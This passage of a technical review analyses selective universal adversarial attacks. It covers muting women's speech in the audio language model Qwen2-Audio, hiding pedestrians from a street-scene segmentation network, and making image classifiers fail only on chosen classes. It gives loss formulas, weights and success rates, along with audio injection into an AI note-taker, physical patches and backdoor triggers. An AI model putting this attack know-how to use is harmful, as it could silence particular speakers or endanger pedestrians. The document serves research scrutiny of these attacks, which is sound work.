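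A comparison within one gender would be more informative, for example whether the men whose speech was silenced were the ones the model had mistaken for women. The published figures don't show whether they were. The model misjudged the gender of 7.3% of speakers. If all of those speakers were men, they would make up about 14.6% of the men's recordings, almost exactly the share that the mute-women segment silenced by mistake. If the errors were split evenly between the genders, the misjudged men could account for only half of that share.

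Even a clear trend within each gender would not establish the cause. A high-pitched voice might both raise the model's estimate that the speaker is a woman and make the end token more likely, through separate routes in the network. The two measurements would then be correlated, but changing the estimate would not change which speakers' transcripts are silenced.

To find out, someone would have to change the model's internal representation of gender and see whether the outcome changes. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) does this for language in Whisper large-v3. The experiment finds the part of the encoder's vectors that carries information about language and edits it, using 2,345 test recordings in 14 languages. Every edit made Whisper less likely to pick the original language, but only an edit towards a particular other language made that language more likely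 and moved the transcript into it. This difference shows that the direction of the edit matters, so the outcome isn't just a response to disturbance.

To test the gender attack in the same way, researchers could put the mute-women segment in front of women's recordings, shift the encoder's vectors towards "male", and check whether the transcripts return. Shifts of the same size in unrelated directions would be the control. If only the shift towards "male" restored the text, the claim about gender perception would have much stronger support. The Whisper result makes it plausible that an encoder's information about language can steer a transcript, but that experiment used no adversarial segment and concerned language rather than gender, in a different model.

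### Was this the first selective universal attack?

In the version published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Ma and colleagues present their work as "a novel class of selective universal acoustic attacks". This claim covers only acoustic attacks, and researchers had already built attacks with the same structure for images. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues computed one fixed pattern that hid pedestrians from a street-scene model but left the rest of the scene intact. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) claimed to be the first to create a single perturbation that causes errors only on chosen classes of image, using separate losses for the chosen classes and the rest. In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues listed this kind of selectivity as one of three main challenges for universal attacks, reasoning that an attack on every class soon attracts attention.

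The 2017 and 2020 claims are compatible if we distinguish what the attacker selects. Metzen and colleagues select pixels within an image, while *CD-UAP* selects whole images. *CD-UAP* concedes that an attack that spares some inputs is not strictly universal, but keeps the name because the attacker still adds the perturbation to every image.

Earlier audio research had already used "selective" for two other kinds of attack. One alters a recording so that one speech recogniser mishears it and another does not, and it needs a new alteration for each recording. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, which suppresses one of two simultaneous speakers in the transcript, whatever the speaker's gender or language. Neither kind uses one fixed sound whose effect depends on an attribute of the speaker, so the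 narrow claim of Ma and colleagues appears to hold, although the general idea is at least eight years older than their paper.

Unlike the image attacks, the gender attack selects inputs by an attribute that the model doesn't need to output. *CD-UAP* selects images by class, which a classifier has to compute to do its job, whereas a transcript doesn't need to record whether a man or a woman spoke. The gender attack's success means that an attacker can select by an attribute that plays no part in the task, as long as the model's processing retains some trace of it. Language is an intermediate case, because a model has to work out which language is being spoken in order to transcribe it.

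### What remains untested

Ma and colleagues tried the selective attacks only on Qwen2-Audio. They chose it because it was more widely used than Granite-Speech and easier to attack, so the results probably show the attacks in favourable conditions. Granite-Speech had already been harder to mute with beam search, even when the attacker wanted to silence everyone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the gender or language attack on any model.

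The experiments tested only gender and language, which are both unusually easy to hear. Accent, age or a speech impairment might leave a weaker trace in the model and overlap more between groups. The audiobook labels divide readers into male and female, so the experiment doesn't show how the attack would affect children, people who are neither, or anyone whose voice is unusual for their gender. The segment acts on the sound of the voice, so the attack on women actually mutes voices that resemble those labelled female in one collection of audiobooks.

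Each of those recordings has one person reading aloud. A meeting in which men and women take turns or talk over each other has no single value of f(x), and the end token stops the transcript for everyone. A segment at the start might silence the whole meeting if a woman speaks first, or do nothing if a man does, unless the software cuts the audio into pieces and the attacker can put the segment in front of each.

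All the selective segments either blank the transcript or are supposed to leave it alone. Selective versions of the other attacks, such as translating one group's speech instead of transcribing it, would be harder to compute, because the segment would have to control a whole sentence for one group and preserve a whole sentence for the other. A selective attack could also shorten transcripts instead of blanking them. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) relax the muting goal so that the end token may come within the first few tokens instead of first, and suggest that this could make suppression more robust. They applied this to all speech. In a selective attack, it would cut off the target group's transcripts after a few words, and those transcripts would not count toward the blank rate.

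The selective attacks also require white-box access, and nobody has shown that access to the encoder alone would be enough. The encoder-only perturbation of Ziv and colleagues worked across men and women and across American, British and Australian accents, so it was not selective. To select by gender with the same method, an attacker would have to keep the encoder's output unchanged for one group and move it for the other towards an output that makes the language model stop. It is not obvious what that output would be, since no spoken phrase corresponds to the end token.

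Ma and colleagues joined their segments directly to the audio files. An attacker in a room would have to use a loudspeaker, and echoes and background noise would distort the sound before it reached the microphone. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) show in *GhostPrefix* that a fixed segment can still work despite this distortion. They computed segments of about a second for 13 open speech recognition models and shaped them to resemble everyday noises such as notification tones and car horns. Segments that inserted a phrase of the attacker's choice before the real transcript succeeded 97.6% of the time on audio files and 91.5% through a loudspeaker. For segments that replaced the whole transcript, the rates were 93.4% and 89.5%.

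In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues played a segment near the end of a recorded meeting, and an AI note-taking tool added to its summary that the following week's meeting was cancelled. They designed the segments to work for any speaker and tested them only on English, so their results provide no direct evidence about selectivity. A selective segment might lose more of its effect when played in a room than theirs did, because it has to preserve one group's transcripts while changing the other's. Limiting the volume also already removed most of the language attacks' effect.

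## Hiding pedestrians from a street-scene model

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of a camera image. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) consider this method especially interesting for self-driving cars because cameras are cheaper than laser sensors and produce less data.

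Metzen and colleagues wanted a single noise pattern that would remove all pedestrians from such maps and leave everything else in place. They give the example of an attacker trying to deceive an emergency braking system.

The same researchers had just published an easier version of the attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), they computed separate noise for each picture, which hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others. This method requires seeing each picture first, which is impractical against a moving camera.

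### The target map and the loss

For each training image, Metzen and colleagues ran the network on the unaltered picture and edited the labels it predicted. Background pixels, which are those the network did not label as a person, kept their labels. Each pedestrian pixel took the label of the nearest background pixel, so a leg might become pavement and a head the building behind it. The attribute function here applies to pixels, and f(i)=1 if the network labels pixel i as a person, so a pedestrian the network missed counted as background.

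Write tᵢ for the label of pixel i in the edited map, and Lᵢ(δ) for −log P(tᵢ), where P is the probability that the network gives to that label once the pattern δ is on the picture. For an image with n pixels, the loss is

$$J_\omega(\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\,\omega\sum_{i:\,f(i)=1}L_i(\delta)\;+\;(1-\omega)\sum_{i:\,f(i)=0}L_i(\delta)\Big]$$

The search minimises the average of this loss over the training images, and no pixel value may change by more than a limit ε.

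The formula sums over the pixels in each group instead of averaging, so ω also has to compensate for the small number of pedestrian pixels. If pedestrians fill 1% of an image, the two groups have equal weight at ω=0.99. Metzen and colleagues used ω=0.9999 for their main results, which in this example gives hiding about 100 times the weight of preserving.

Metzen and colleagues made two further changes to the search. The first addresses conflicts between pixels. Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per picture, a segmentation network makes one per pixel, so a change to the pattern that corrects one pixel may spoil another. The usual loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about pixels that already have the desired label, so the search may improve those at the expense of pixels that are still wrong. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives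 the desired label a probability above 0.75.

The second change limits overfitting. A full-size pattern for 1024×512 images, with three colour values per pixel, has about 1.6 million adjustable numbers, which the search could fit to quirks of the training images. The researchers instead computed a 512×512 tile and repeated it side by side, which halves the count. Even smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but disturbed the background more.

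### Results on Cityscapes

The experiment used Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, and FCN-8s, one of the first deep networks designed for segmentation. The network's average intersection over union was 64.8% on the 500 validation images. This measure is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover together. Metzen and colleagues computed the pattern on the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians and tested it on the validation images.

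The first table shows the effect of the noise limit ε when ω=0.9999, with ε measured on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Noise limit ε | Pedestrian pixels hidden: training images | Pedestrian pixels hidden: new images | Background preserved: training images | Background preserved: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 87% | 86% |
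| 20 | 100% | 93% | 89% | 87% |

With a limit of 2, the pattern is too weak to hide most pedestrians even in the images used to compute it. With a limit of 10, it hides all the pedestrian pixels in those training images and 92% in new ones, so the remaining 8% is mostly due to overfitting. Metzen and colleagues say people can perceive the pattern at this limit only on closer inspection. Doubling the limit to 20 improves results on the background slightly but hides hardly any more pedestrians.

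The damage to the background is about as large on the training images as on new ones, so it has a different cause. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the search could not find a good enough pattern, or that a repeated tile is too restrictive. Noise computed separately for each image achieved both goals almost perfectly, so the network can produce the desired maps, and the difficulty is finding one pattern that works for every image.

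The second table shows the effect of ω on new images, with ε=10.

| Weight ω on hiding | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None (both groups weighted equally per pixel) | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The first step, from no weight to 0.9, hides 29 points more of the pedestrian pixels and loses 2 points on the background. The last step hides another 4 points of the pedestrian pixels and loses 3 more on the background.

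These percentages understate the side effects because the background is so much larger than the pedestrians. If pedestrians fill 1% of a picture, the main pattern hides about 4,800 pedestrian pixels and changes the labels of about 73,000 background pixels, or about 15 for each pedestrian pixel it hides. Metzen and colleagues conclude that the rest of the map stays "nearly unchanged", which is generous when one background pixel in seven changes. They also acknowledge that the maps look patchy and would probably raise suspicion on close inspection.

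The 92% figure includes any pedestrian pixel given a label other than person, even one such as "rider" or "car" that should still make a vehicle brake. Because the figure is a share of pixels, people close to the camera count for more than people far away. The same average could come from losing a few pixels of every pedestrian's outline or from missing one large pedestrian completely, which would have very different consequences for a braking system.

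### Selecting within an image

The gender attack on Qwen2-Audio distinguishes between whole recordings, but in the pedestrian attack, targets and non-targets usually appear in the same picture. This makes selection harder in one respect. The network labels each pixel using a large area around it, and the areas for neighbouring pixels overlap, so noise that changes the label of a person can also affect the label of the pavement beside them. Metzen and colleagues say this overlap made it unclear in advance whether a universal pattern of this kind would exist.

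An attacker who computes noise for each picture can partly avoid disturbing the background by choosing where to put the noise. When Fischer and colleagues restricted the noise to the person pixels, it still hid most of those pixels at the larger noise limits and preserved the background better at the smaller ones. A fixed pattern can't be restricted this way because it covers people and road alike.

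A segmentation network produces a separate output for each pixel, which also helps the attacker. An attack can remove a person from the output and keep the car next to them, because the network has no equivalent of the end token, which stops a whole transcript.

### What the experiment left out

Metzen and colleagues added the noise to digital images and did not test a braking system. They say their method does not directly allow an attack in the physical world. Bär and colleagues describe self-driving cars as combining cameras with radar and laser sensors, so a pedestrian missing from the camera's map could still appear in the radar or laser data.

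The researchers tried to hide only pedestrians, and only from the network FCN-8s. Their pattern, reused unchanged on CamVid, another street dataset, hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. To test transfer to another network, PSPNet, they used a different pattern, designed to produce the same street map for every picture. It cut PSPNet's intersection over union from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output matched the attacker's map by only 9.5%. If the pedestrian pattern transfers in the same way, it would damage another network's whole output and no longer be selective.

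### Removing one class in later work

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a second network to generate noise for each picture instead of using a fixed pattern. They tried to relabel each pedestrian or rider pixel as the class the network under attack ranked second, rather than as the nearest background class. On Cityscapes the attack changed 74.7% of the target pixels and preserved 91.4% of the others. The fixed pattern of Metzen and colleagues hid 83% at about the same level of preservation, so tailoring the noise to each picture gave no obvious advantage. The comparison is rough, because the two teams trained their own copies of the network and chose different target classes. A larger generator also did better. The 74.7% result came from a generator 4% as large as the network under attack, and one twice as large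 as that network reached 96%.

Other researchers have carried out single-class attacks in the physical world. Many physical attacks hide a person from an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) dates early demonstrations with printed patches to 2019, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) continues that approach. When someone holds or wears such a patch, the attacker chooses whom to hide by deciding who carries it, so the attack does not need to distinguish people from cars across the whole scene.

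A sticker on the camera lens is closer to the 2017 attack, because it covers every picture the camera takes. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues designed one to hide stop signs from the detector YOLOv5. They trained the sticker with a loss that rewards lower confidence in stop signs and penalises changes in the detector's confidence in other classes. They tested the printed sticker on a camera filming driving videos played on a computer screen.

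| Sticker on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random pattern of the same kind | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |

The random sticker shows how much of the damage comes from obstructing the lens. Compared with it, the optimised pattern hides about 22 percentage points more of the stop signs and only 2 points more of the other objects. The pattern is therefore quite selective, but the sticker as a whole is not. A driver-assistance system that missed a fifth of all other objects would probably attract attention. Zolfi and colleagues also deceived a real Tesla, but they used plain coloured stickers, so that demonstration provides no evidence about selectivity.

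Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) got much stronger physical results with a different kind of sensor. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, they attacked object detectors that look for drones in images made from radio signals. They transmitted a repeating signal designed to hide one drone model and leave others detectable, with a loss term for each aim. They tested five detectors at three distances. In 14 of the 15 tests, the detector missed at least 87.5% of the target drone's signals, and in the other it missed 71.5%. The detectors missed between 2.9% and 18.3% of the other drones' signals. They would have missed some of these anyway, and the miss rate rose by at most about 12 percentage points compared with recordings without an attack.

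The tests used idle drones in an office, at fixed distances of up to seven metres. The over-the-air results cover only one drone model, and digital tests on other models were less consistent. For one of those models, two of the five detectors kept an average precision of at least 0.9 out of 1 under attack. The experiment still shows that a fixed signal can remain selective after travelling through the air, a question Metzen and colleagues had left open.

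An attacker who can tamper with training data can also remove a class with a backdoor, as in *ConSeg* (2025). In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained segmentation models to relabel an object as road when a small trigger appears on it. On one model, the attack succeeded 94% of the time for cars, 75% for people and 1% for trains. They chose cars and road because the model represents these two classes similarly, whereas it represents trains differently from most other classes. Placing the trigger beside the car instead of on it cut the success rate to 70%, so the trigger's position partly determines which object is relabelled. The paper also defines a conditional version in which a car disappears only if it carries the trigger and is red.

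The most recent segmentation models don't have a fixed list of classes. With SAM3, a user types a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and the model marks every matching object. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed one noise pattern with the same limit of 10 that Metzen and colleagues used. They tested it on video with SAM3 and two related models. For text requests, the average intersection over union fell from 70.2% to 4.6%. The pattern was less effective when the user drew a box around the object, and on one dataset SAM3 still scored 39.6%.

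Fixed noise patterns therefore still work against current models, but the one from Zhou and colleagues hides whatever object the user asks SAM3 to find. The loss used to create it has no term for preserving other objects, and they did not test whether a pattern could stop SAM3 from finding people while still letting it find cars.

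## Fooling an image classifier on chosen classes only

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so a selective attack on it has to choose among pictures rather than pixels within a scene. Two 2020 studies from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) showed how to do this with one fixed perturbation. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues made networks misclassify pictures from a few chosen classes, such as aircraft, and accepted any wrong label. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues also chose which wrong label the network would give, so that it would read a right-turn sign as a left-turn sign, for example.

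Both studies use a two-part objective like the one behind the pedestrian attack, with f(x)=1 for images from the chosen classes. Much of their work went into finding two losses where neither dominates the other.

### A loss that stops once the picture is wrong

For each picture, a classifier computes a score for every class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. Write zᵢ for the score of class i with the perturbation on the picture, and c for the class the network picked before the attack. For pictures in the target group, Zhang and colleagues use a bounded logit loss:

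$$L_{\text{attack}}=\max\Big(z_c-\max_{i\neq c} z_i,\;0\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives a picture a score of 12 for "airliner" and 9 for "warplane", its second choice. The loss is the difference, 3. If the perturbation lowers the airliner score to 8 and leaves the warplane score at 9, the difference is −1 and the loss is 0. The network now misclassifies the picture, so lowering the airliner score further doesn't help the attacker.

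For pictures in the non-target group, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability the network still gives to its original choice.

The bound matters because both losses act on the same perturbation. If an attacker instead reversed the cross-entropy for the target group and minimised log P(c), the attack loss would have no lower bound. The search could then keep improving its total by making the network ever more wrong about pictures it already misclassifies, even if results got worse on the pictures it should preserve. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that a perturbation can lower the right class's score more easily than raise it, which would further favour an unbounded attack loss. For a similar reason, Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network was confident enough in the desired label.

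Each step of the search updates the perturbation using a small batch of pictures. Zhang and colleagues draw half of each batch from the target classes and half from the rest. With 5 target classes out of 100, a random batch of 128 pictures would contain only about six from the target classes.

They compared designs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with the first five classes as targets. Without an attack, their network correctly classified 65.2% of target pictures and 70.4% of the others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each design removed.

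| Design | Target classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes only, no preservation loss | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| Both losses, cross-entropy for the attack | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Both losses, unbounded logit for the attack | 63.4 | 47.1 |
| Both losses, bounded logit for the attack (full method) | 48.8 | 17.3 |
| Full method, but random batches | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Random batches, attack loss multiplied by 19 | 48.2 | 19.4 |

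When the search used only pictures from the target classes, accuracy fell to 2.0% on those classes and 16.8% on the others, so the perturbation was barely selective. Adding a preservation loss hardly helped when the attack loss was unbounded. Bounding the attack loss reduced the damage to other classes by about two thirds, but also weakened the attack on the target classes by about 14 points.

The balanced batches contributed less than the bound. With random batches and equal weight per picture, the attack did almost nothing, because pictures to preserve outnumbered target pictures by 19 to 1. Multiplying the attack loss by 19 restored nearly all of the attack's effect. Giving the two groups equal total weight matters most, and drawing equal numbers of pictures from each works slightly better than reweighting the loss. The advantage of about two points might be partly chance, since Zhang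 and colleagues elsewhere report drops of 49.0 and 16.5 points, instead of 48.8 and 17.3, for what appears to be the same attack.

### Some classes are much easier to single out

The larger tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited pixel changes to 15 on the 0–255 scale. Each attack targeted three classes. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on two convolutional networks, the 16-layer VGG16 and the 152-layer ResNet152.

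| Target classes | VGG16: target | VGG16: others | ResNet152: target | ResNet152: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 69.3 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| Sharks | 53.3 | 16.8 | 61.3 | 12.9 |
| Frogs | 46.0 | 19.5 | 48.0 | 17.2 |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 42.7 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Space objects | 20.0 | 18.5 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

On ResNet152, the aircraft attack cut accuracy on aircraft from 86.0% to 7.3%. On VGG16, the attack on space objects reduced accuracy on other classes nearly as much as on its targets, so it was barely selective. The choice of target classes strongly affected how far accuracy fell on those classes but had little effect on the other classes, where the drop stayed between 12.9 and 20.4 percentage points across all four networks in the study.

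Each group of three classes has only 150 test pictures, 50 per class, so small differences between groups may be chance. The gap between aircraft and space objects is too large to be chance. Part of it arises because VGG16 got only 56.7% of space objects right before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose. But the attack also removed a smaller share of that accuracy, about a third, compared with nearly nine tenths for aircraft.

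Similar classes may be easier to attack together, since one pattern could exploit what they have in common, but the evidence is mixed. Some of the CIFAR-100 results support the idea. The dataset's classes form 20 families of five, and attacks on two families at once generally worked less well than attacks on one. However, the attack on the racket, radiator and radio classes, which are close alphabetically but otherwise have little in common, was about as selective as the attack on frogs.

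How selective the attack was also varied widely between families. On one network, an attack on natural outdoor scenes lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on those classes and 12.1 points on the others, while an attack on flowers lowered it by 30.8 points on flowers and 24.2 points on the others. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why flowers are so much harder to single out.

Selectivity also depends on how many classes the attacker targets. On CIFAR-100, the difference between the accuracy drops on targeted and non-targeted classes shrank from 32.5 points with five target classes to 17.7 with ten and 12.5 with about twenty. It grew again once the attack covered more than 90 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an attack on seven of them lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on those seven and by only 4.7 on the other three. Perturbations are evidently more selective when there are few classes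 to attack or few to spare than when the classes are evenly divided.

An attacker needs only part of the training set. With 100 pictures per class, less than a tenth of ImageNet, the aircraft attack on ResNet50 lowered accuracy by 52.0 points on aircraft and 14.6 on other classes. With the full training set, the drops were 65.3 and 16.8.

### What happens to average accuracy

Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2021 survey that selective attacks are stealthier because a system under such an attack "would only misbehave" on a picture from a target class. Their own figures don't support the word "only", even for the aircraft attack on ResNet152, the most selective of the ImageNet results.

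Aircraft make up 3 of the 1,000 classes. If every class is equally common, the drop in average accuracy is

$$0.003\times 78.7\;+\;0.997\times 16.1\;\approx\;0.2+16.1\;=\;16.3\text{ points}$$

The attack lowers average accuracy from about 78% to 62%, and more than 98% of that drop comes from classes it was supposed to spare. In 100,000 pictures, the network would misclassify about 236 more aircraft and about 16,000 more pictures of other things, or 68 for each additional misclassified aircraft.

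An operator who regularly checked the network against pictures with known labels would quickly notice the drop in accuracy. In a sample of 200, the network would normally get about 157 right, give or take six, but only about 124 under attack. Many systems run without such checks, and their operators could miss a drop of this size.

The attack is still much less conspicuous than its non-selective equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method against all classes, with a lower noise limit of 10, it changed 90.2% of ResNet152's predictions. Their claim of stealth is fair compared with that attack, but the selective attack would still cause many more mistakes than usual on pictures unrelated to aircraft.

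The balance also depends on how often aircraft appear in the system's input. If they made up about 17% of the pictures, as they might for a camera near an airport, the additional errors would be split evenly between aircraft and everything else. If all 1,000 classes were equally common, the drop on other classes would have to shrink from 16.1 points to about 0.24 to produce the same even split.

### Uneven transfer between networks

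Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an aircraft perturbation computed on one network works on another. The table shows the accuracy drops they reported for some of the network pairs.

| Computed on | Tested on | Aircraft (published) | Others (published) | Aircraft (recalculated) | Others (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | VGG19 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 43.3 | 14.9 |
| VGG16 | ResNet152 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
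| ResNet50 | ResNet152 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| ResNet152 | ResNet50 | 34.7 | 15.2 | 32.7 | 13.0 |
| ResNet152 | VGG16 | 54.7 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 18.7 |

In every row of the published results, the starting accuracy listed is that of the network used to compute the perturbation, even when a different network is under attack. If Zhang and colleagues subtracted from that figure, they measured some drops from the wrong baseline, which would explain how noise of this strength could apparently lower ResNet152's accuracy on the other classes by only 0.02 points. The recalculated columns use the tested network's own accuracy instead.

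In both sets of figures, perturbations transfer far better from ResNets to VGG networks than the other way round. Perturbations from ResNets damage VGG networks and remain partly selective, while a perturbation from VGG16 does little to a ResNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer well within a family of networks. That holds for the two VGG networks, but the ResNet152 perturbation did more damage to VGG16 than to ResNet50, possibly because VGG networks are easier to disturb.

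Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, found that perturbations that don't select by class transfer unevenly between models. With the loss that transferred best in their direct searches, a perturbation computed on ResNet-50 changed 80.9% of VGG-16's predictions and 57.5% of GoogLeNet's. One computed on VGG-19 changed 92.5% of VGG-16's predictions but only 52.5% of GoogLeNet's. Weng and colleagues describe the losses from both KAIST studies but compare only non-selective attacks in their experiments, so their results don't independently check the selective ones.

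### Moving one class into another

Benz and colleagues wanted the network to classify images from one source class as one particular wrong class, called the sink class. This sharpens the conflict between the two losses, because a pattern that makes the network classify a right-turn sign as a left-turn sign contains something the network associates with left turns, and the same pattern is on every other sign.

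Write s for the sink class. The attack loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\max\Big(z_c-\max_{i\neq c} z_i,\;0\Big)+\max\Big(\max_{i\neq s} z_i-z_s,\;-D\Big)$$

The first part is the bounded loss from *CD-UAP*, which pushes the picture out of its original class. The second part falls as the perturbation raises the sink class's score relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once the sink class leads by a margin D. Suppose the network scores a sign 10 for its original class, "right turn", and 6 for the sink class, "left turn", and D is 2. Both parts equal 4. When the perturbation has changed the scores to 7 and 9, the first part is 0 and the second is −2, and neither can fall further. The preservation loss is the same cross-entropy as in *CD-UAP*, with a weight α of 1, and each batch again contains equal numbers from the two groups.

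Benz and colleagues picked ten random pairs of source and sink classes for each of five datasets. The success and false-positive rates count only predictions that change to the sink class. The table gives averages over the ten pairs for most of the networks they tested.

| Dataset | Network | Success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | VGG-16 | 86.7% | 1.2% |
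| German traffic signs, 43 classes | ResNet-20 | 78.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | VGG-16 | 76.2% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 16.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Inception-V3 | 73.2% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MobileNet-V2 | 77.2% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ResNet-20 | 81.7% | 24.7% |
| Satellite images, 10 classes | ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 26.6% |
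| Household objects, 98 classes | ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 31.9% |

The traffic-sign results are by far the most selective. On VGG-16, one perturbation turned 89.0% of "turn right ahead" signs into "turn left ahead" and did the same to only 0.2% of other signs. Another turned 95.0% of 20 km/h speed limits into 120 km/h limits, with a false-positive rate of 1.9%. Benz and colleagues suggest that signs are easy targets because signs in a class look nearly identical, while photographs of most objects vary widely. Success still depended on the pair of classes and the network. A perturbation that turned "no passing" into a ban on trucks worked on 87.1% of signs for VGG-16 but 53.1% for ResNet-20.

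If all 43 kinds of sign were equally common, a set of 100,000 signs would contain about 2,300 from the source class. At VGG-16's average rates, about 2,000 of these would move to the sink class, along with about 1,100 other signs. Roughly two thirds of the affected signs would therefore be from the source class, as the attacker intended.

The same calculation gives a very different result for ImageNet. Of 100,000 pictures, 100 belong to the source class, and about 76 of those move to the sink class, along with about 17,600 other pictures. If the sink class were "lab coat", the network would give that label to more than one picture in six, when it normally gives it to about one in a thousand. An operator could notice this in the predictions without knowing the correct labels. A sink class gives the attacker more control, but it also concentrates the side effects on one label, which makes them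 easier to spot than the scattered errors of the aircraft attack.

The false-positive rate leaves out pictures that the perturbation moves into a third class. The preservation loss discourages such errors, but Benz and colleagues don't report how many occur. By contrast, the accuracy drops in *CD-UAP* reflect errors of every kind.

### Trading success for fewer side effects

Benz and colleagues kept α at 1 in their main experiments, but they also tested other values on ResNet-50, apparently with only one pair, photocopier to castle.

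| Weight α | Success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Doubling α from 1 to 2 cut the false-positive rate by more than half and lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points, so a careful attacker could probably cause fewer side effects than the main ImageNet results suggest. At α=10 the preservation loss dominated, and the best perturbation the search found had no effect. This was one of the easiest ImageNet pairs, though, and the tradeoff was worse on a CIFAR-10 pair, where raising α from 1 to 2 cut the false-positive rate from 28.0% to 15.3% but also cut the success rate from 84.6% to 70.8%.

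Even a rate of 9.0% would send nearly 9,000 of 100,000 ImageNet pictures to the sink class, so a better choice of α doesn't make the attack hard to notice.

The preservation loss is as necessary here as in *CD-UAP*. When Benz and colleagues removed it, the perturbation sent 98.7% of non-target pictures to the sink class on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on ImageNet. Bounding the attack loss also helped. With cross-entropy instead, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was roughly the same, at 85.9% over four pairs, but 49.3% of the other pictures also moved, compared with about 26% for the bounded loss. Raising the margin D increased the success rate only up to a point, while the false-positive rate kept rising almost linearly.

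With fewer training pictures, the perturbation was weaker on both groups. On ImageNet, 250 pictures per class gave a success rate of 86.0% and a false-positive rate of 12.5%. With 50 pictures per class, the rates were 50.0% and 2.9%.

Benz and colleagues report no tests on networks other than the one used in the search. The results of Weng and colleagues suggest that the perturbations would transfer poorly. They computed perturbations that push all pictures towards one chosen class, without sparing any source class. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 succeeded on 77.0% of pictures for ResNet-50 itself, but on an average of only 11.8% for three other networks. For VGG-19, success fell from 79.4% to 0.8%. Transfer would be even harder for a perturbation that also has to spare most classes.

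### Several source classes and a printed patch

Benz and colleagues also tried to move several ImageNet classes into the same sink class. They used groups of three, such as wigs, photocopiers and flagpoles, all to be classified as castles. On VGG-16, the average success rate was 69.5% and the false-positive rate was 27.8%, compared with 76.2% and 17.6% for single source classes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of classes, but it agrees with the finding in *CD-UAP* that longer target lists make a perturbation less selective.

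Benz and colleagues also tried to send several source classes to several different sink classes. They mention "limited success" but give no figures.

For a physical version, they replaced the faint noise with a round patch that can contain any colours but covers only part of the picture. They computed patches for three pairs of classes on VGG-16.

| Source class and sink class | Success rate | False-positive rate |
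|---|---|---|
| Hammer to hummingbird | 80.0% | 42.7% |
| Screwdriver to go-kart | 92.0% | 44.9% |
| Coffee mug to chocolate sauce | 96.0% | 41.6% |

The patches change the labels of source objects about twice as often as those of other objects. But the false-positive rate is above 40%, so an attacker who put the hammer patch in view of a camera would make the classifier label a large share of all objects as hummingbirds. These rates come from the ImageNet test. The physical evidence is a few photographs in which each patch changes the label of an object from the source class but not the label of another object. These are too few to show how often the patches would work in a real scene, or how much distance, lighting and viewing angle would change the result.

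### Computing a perturbation without any pictures

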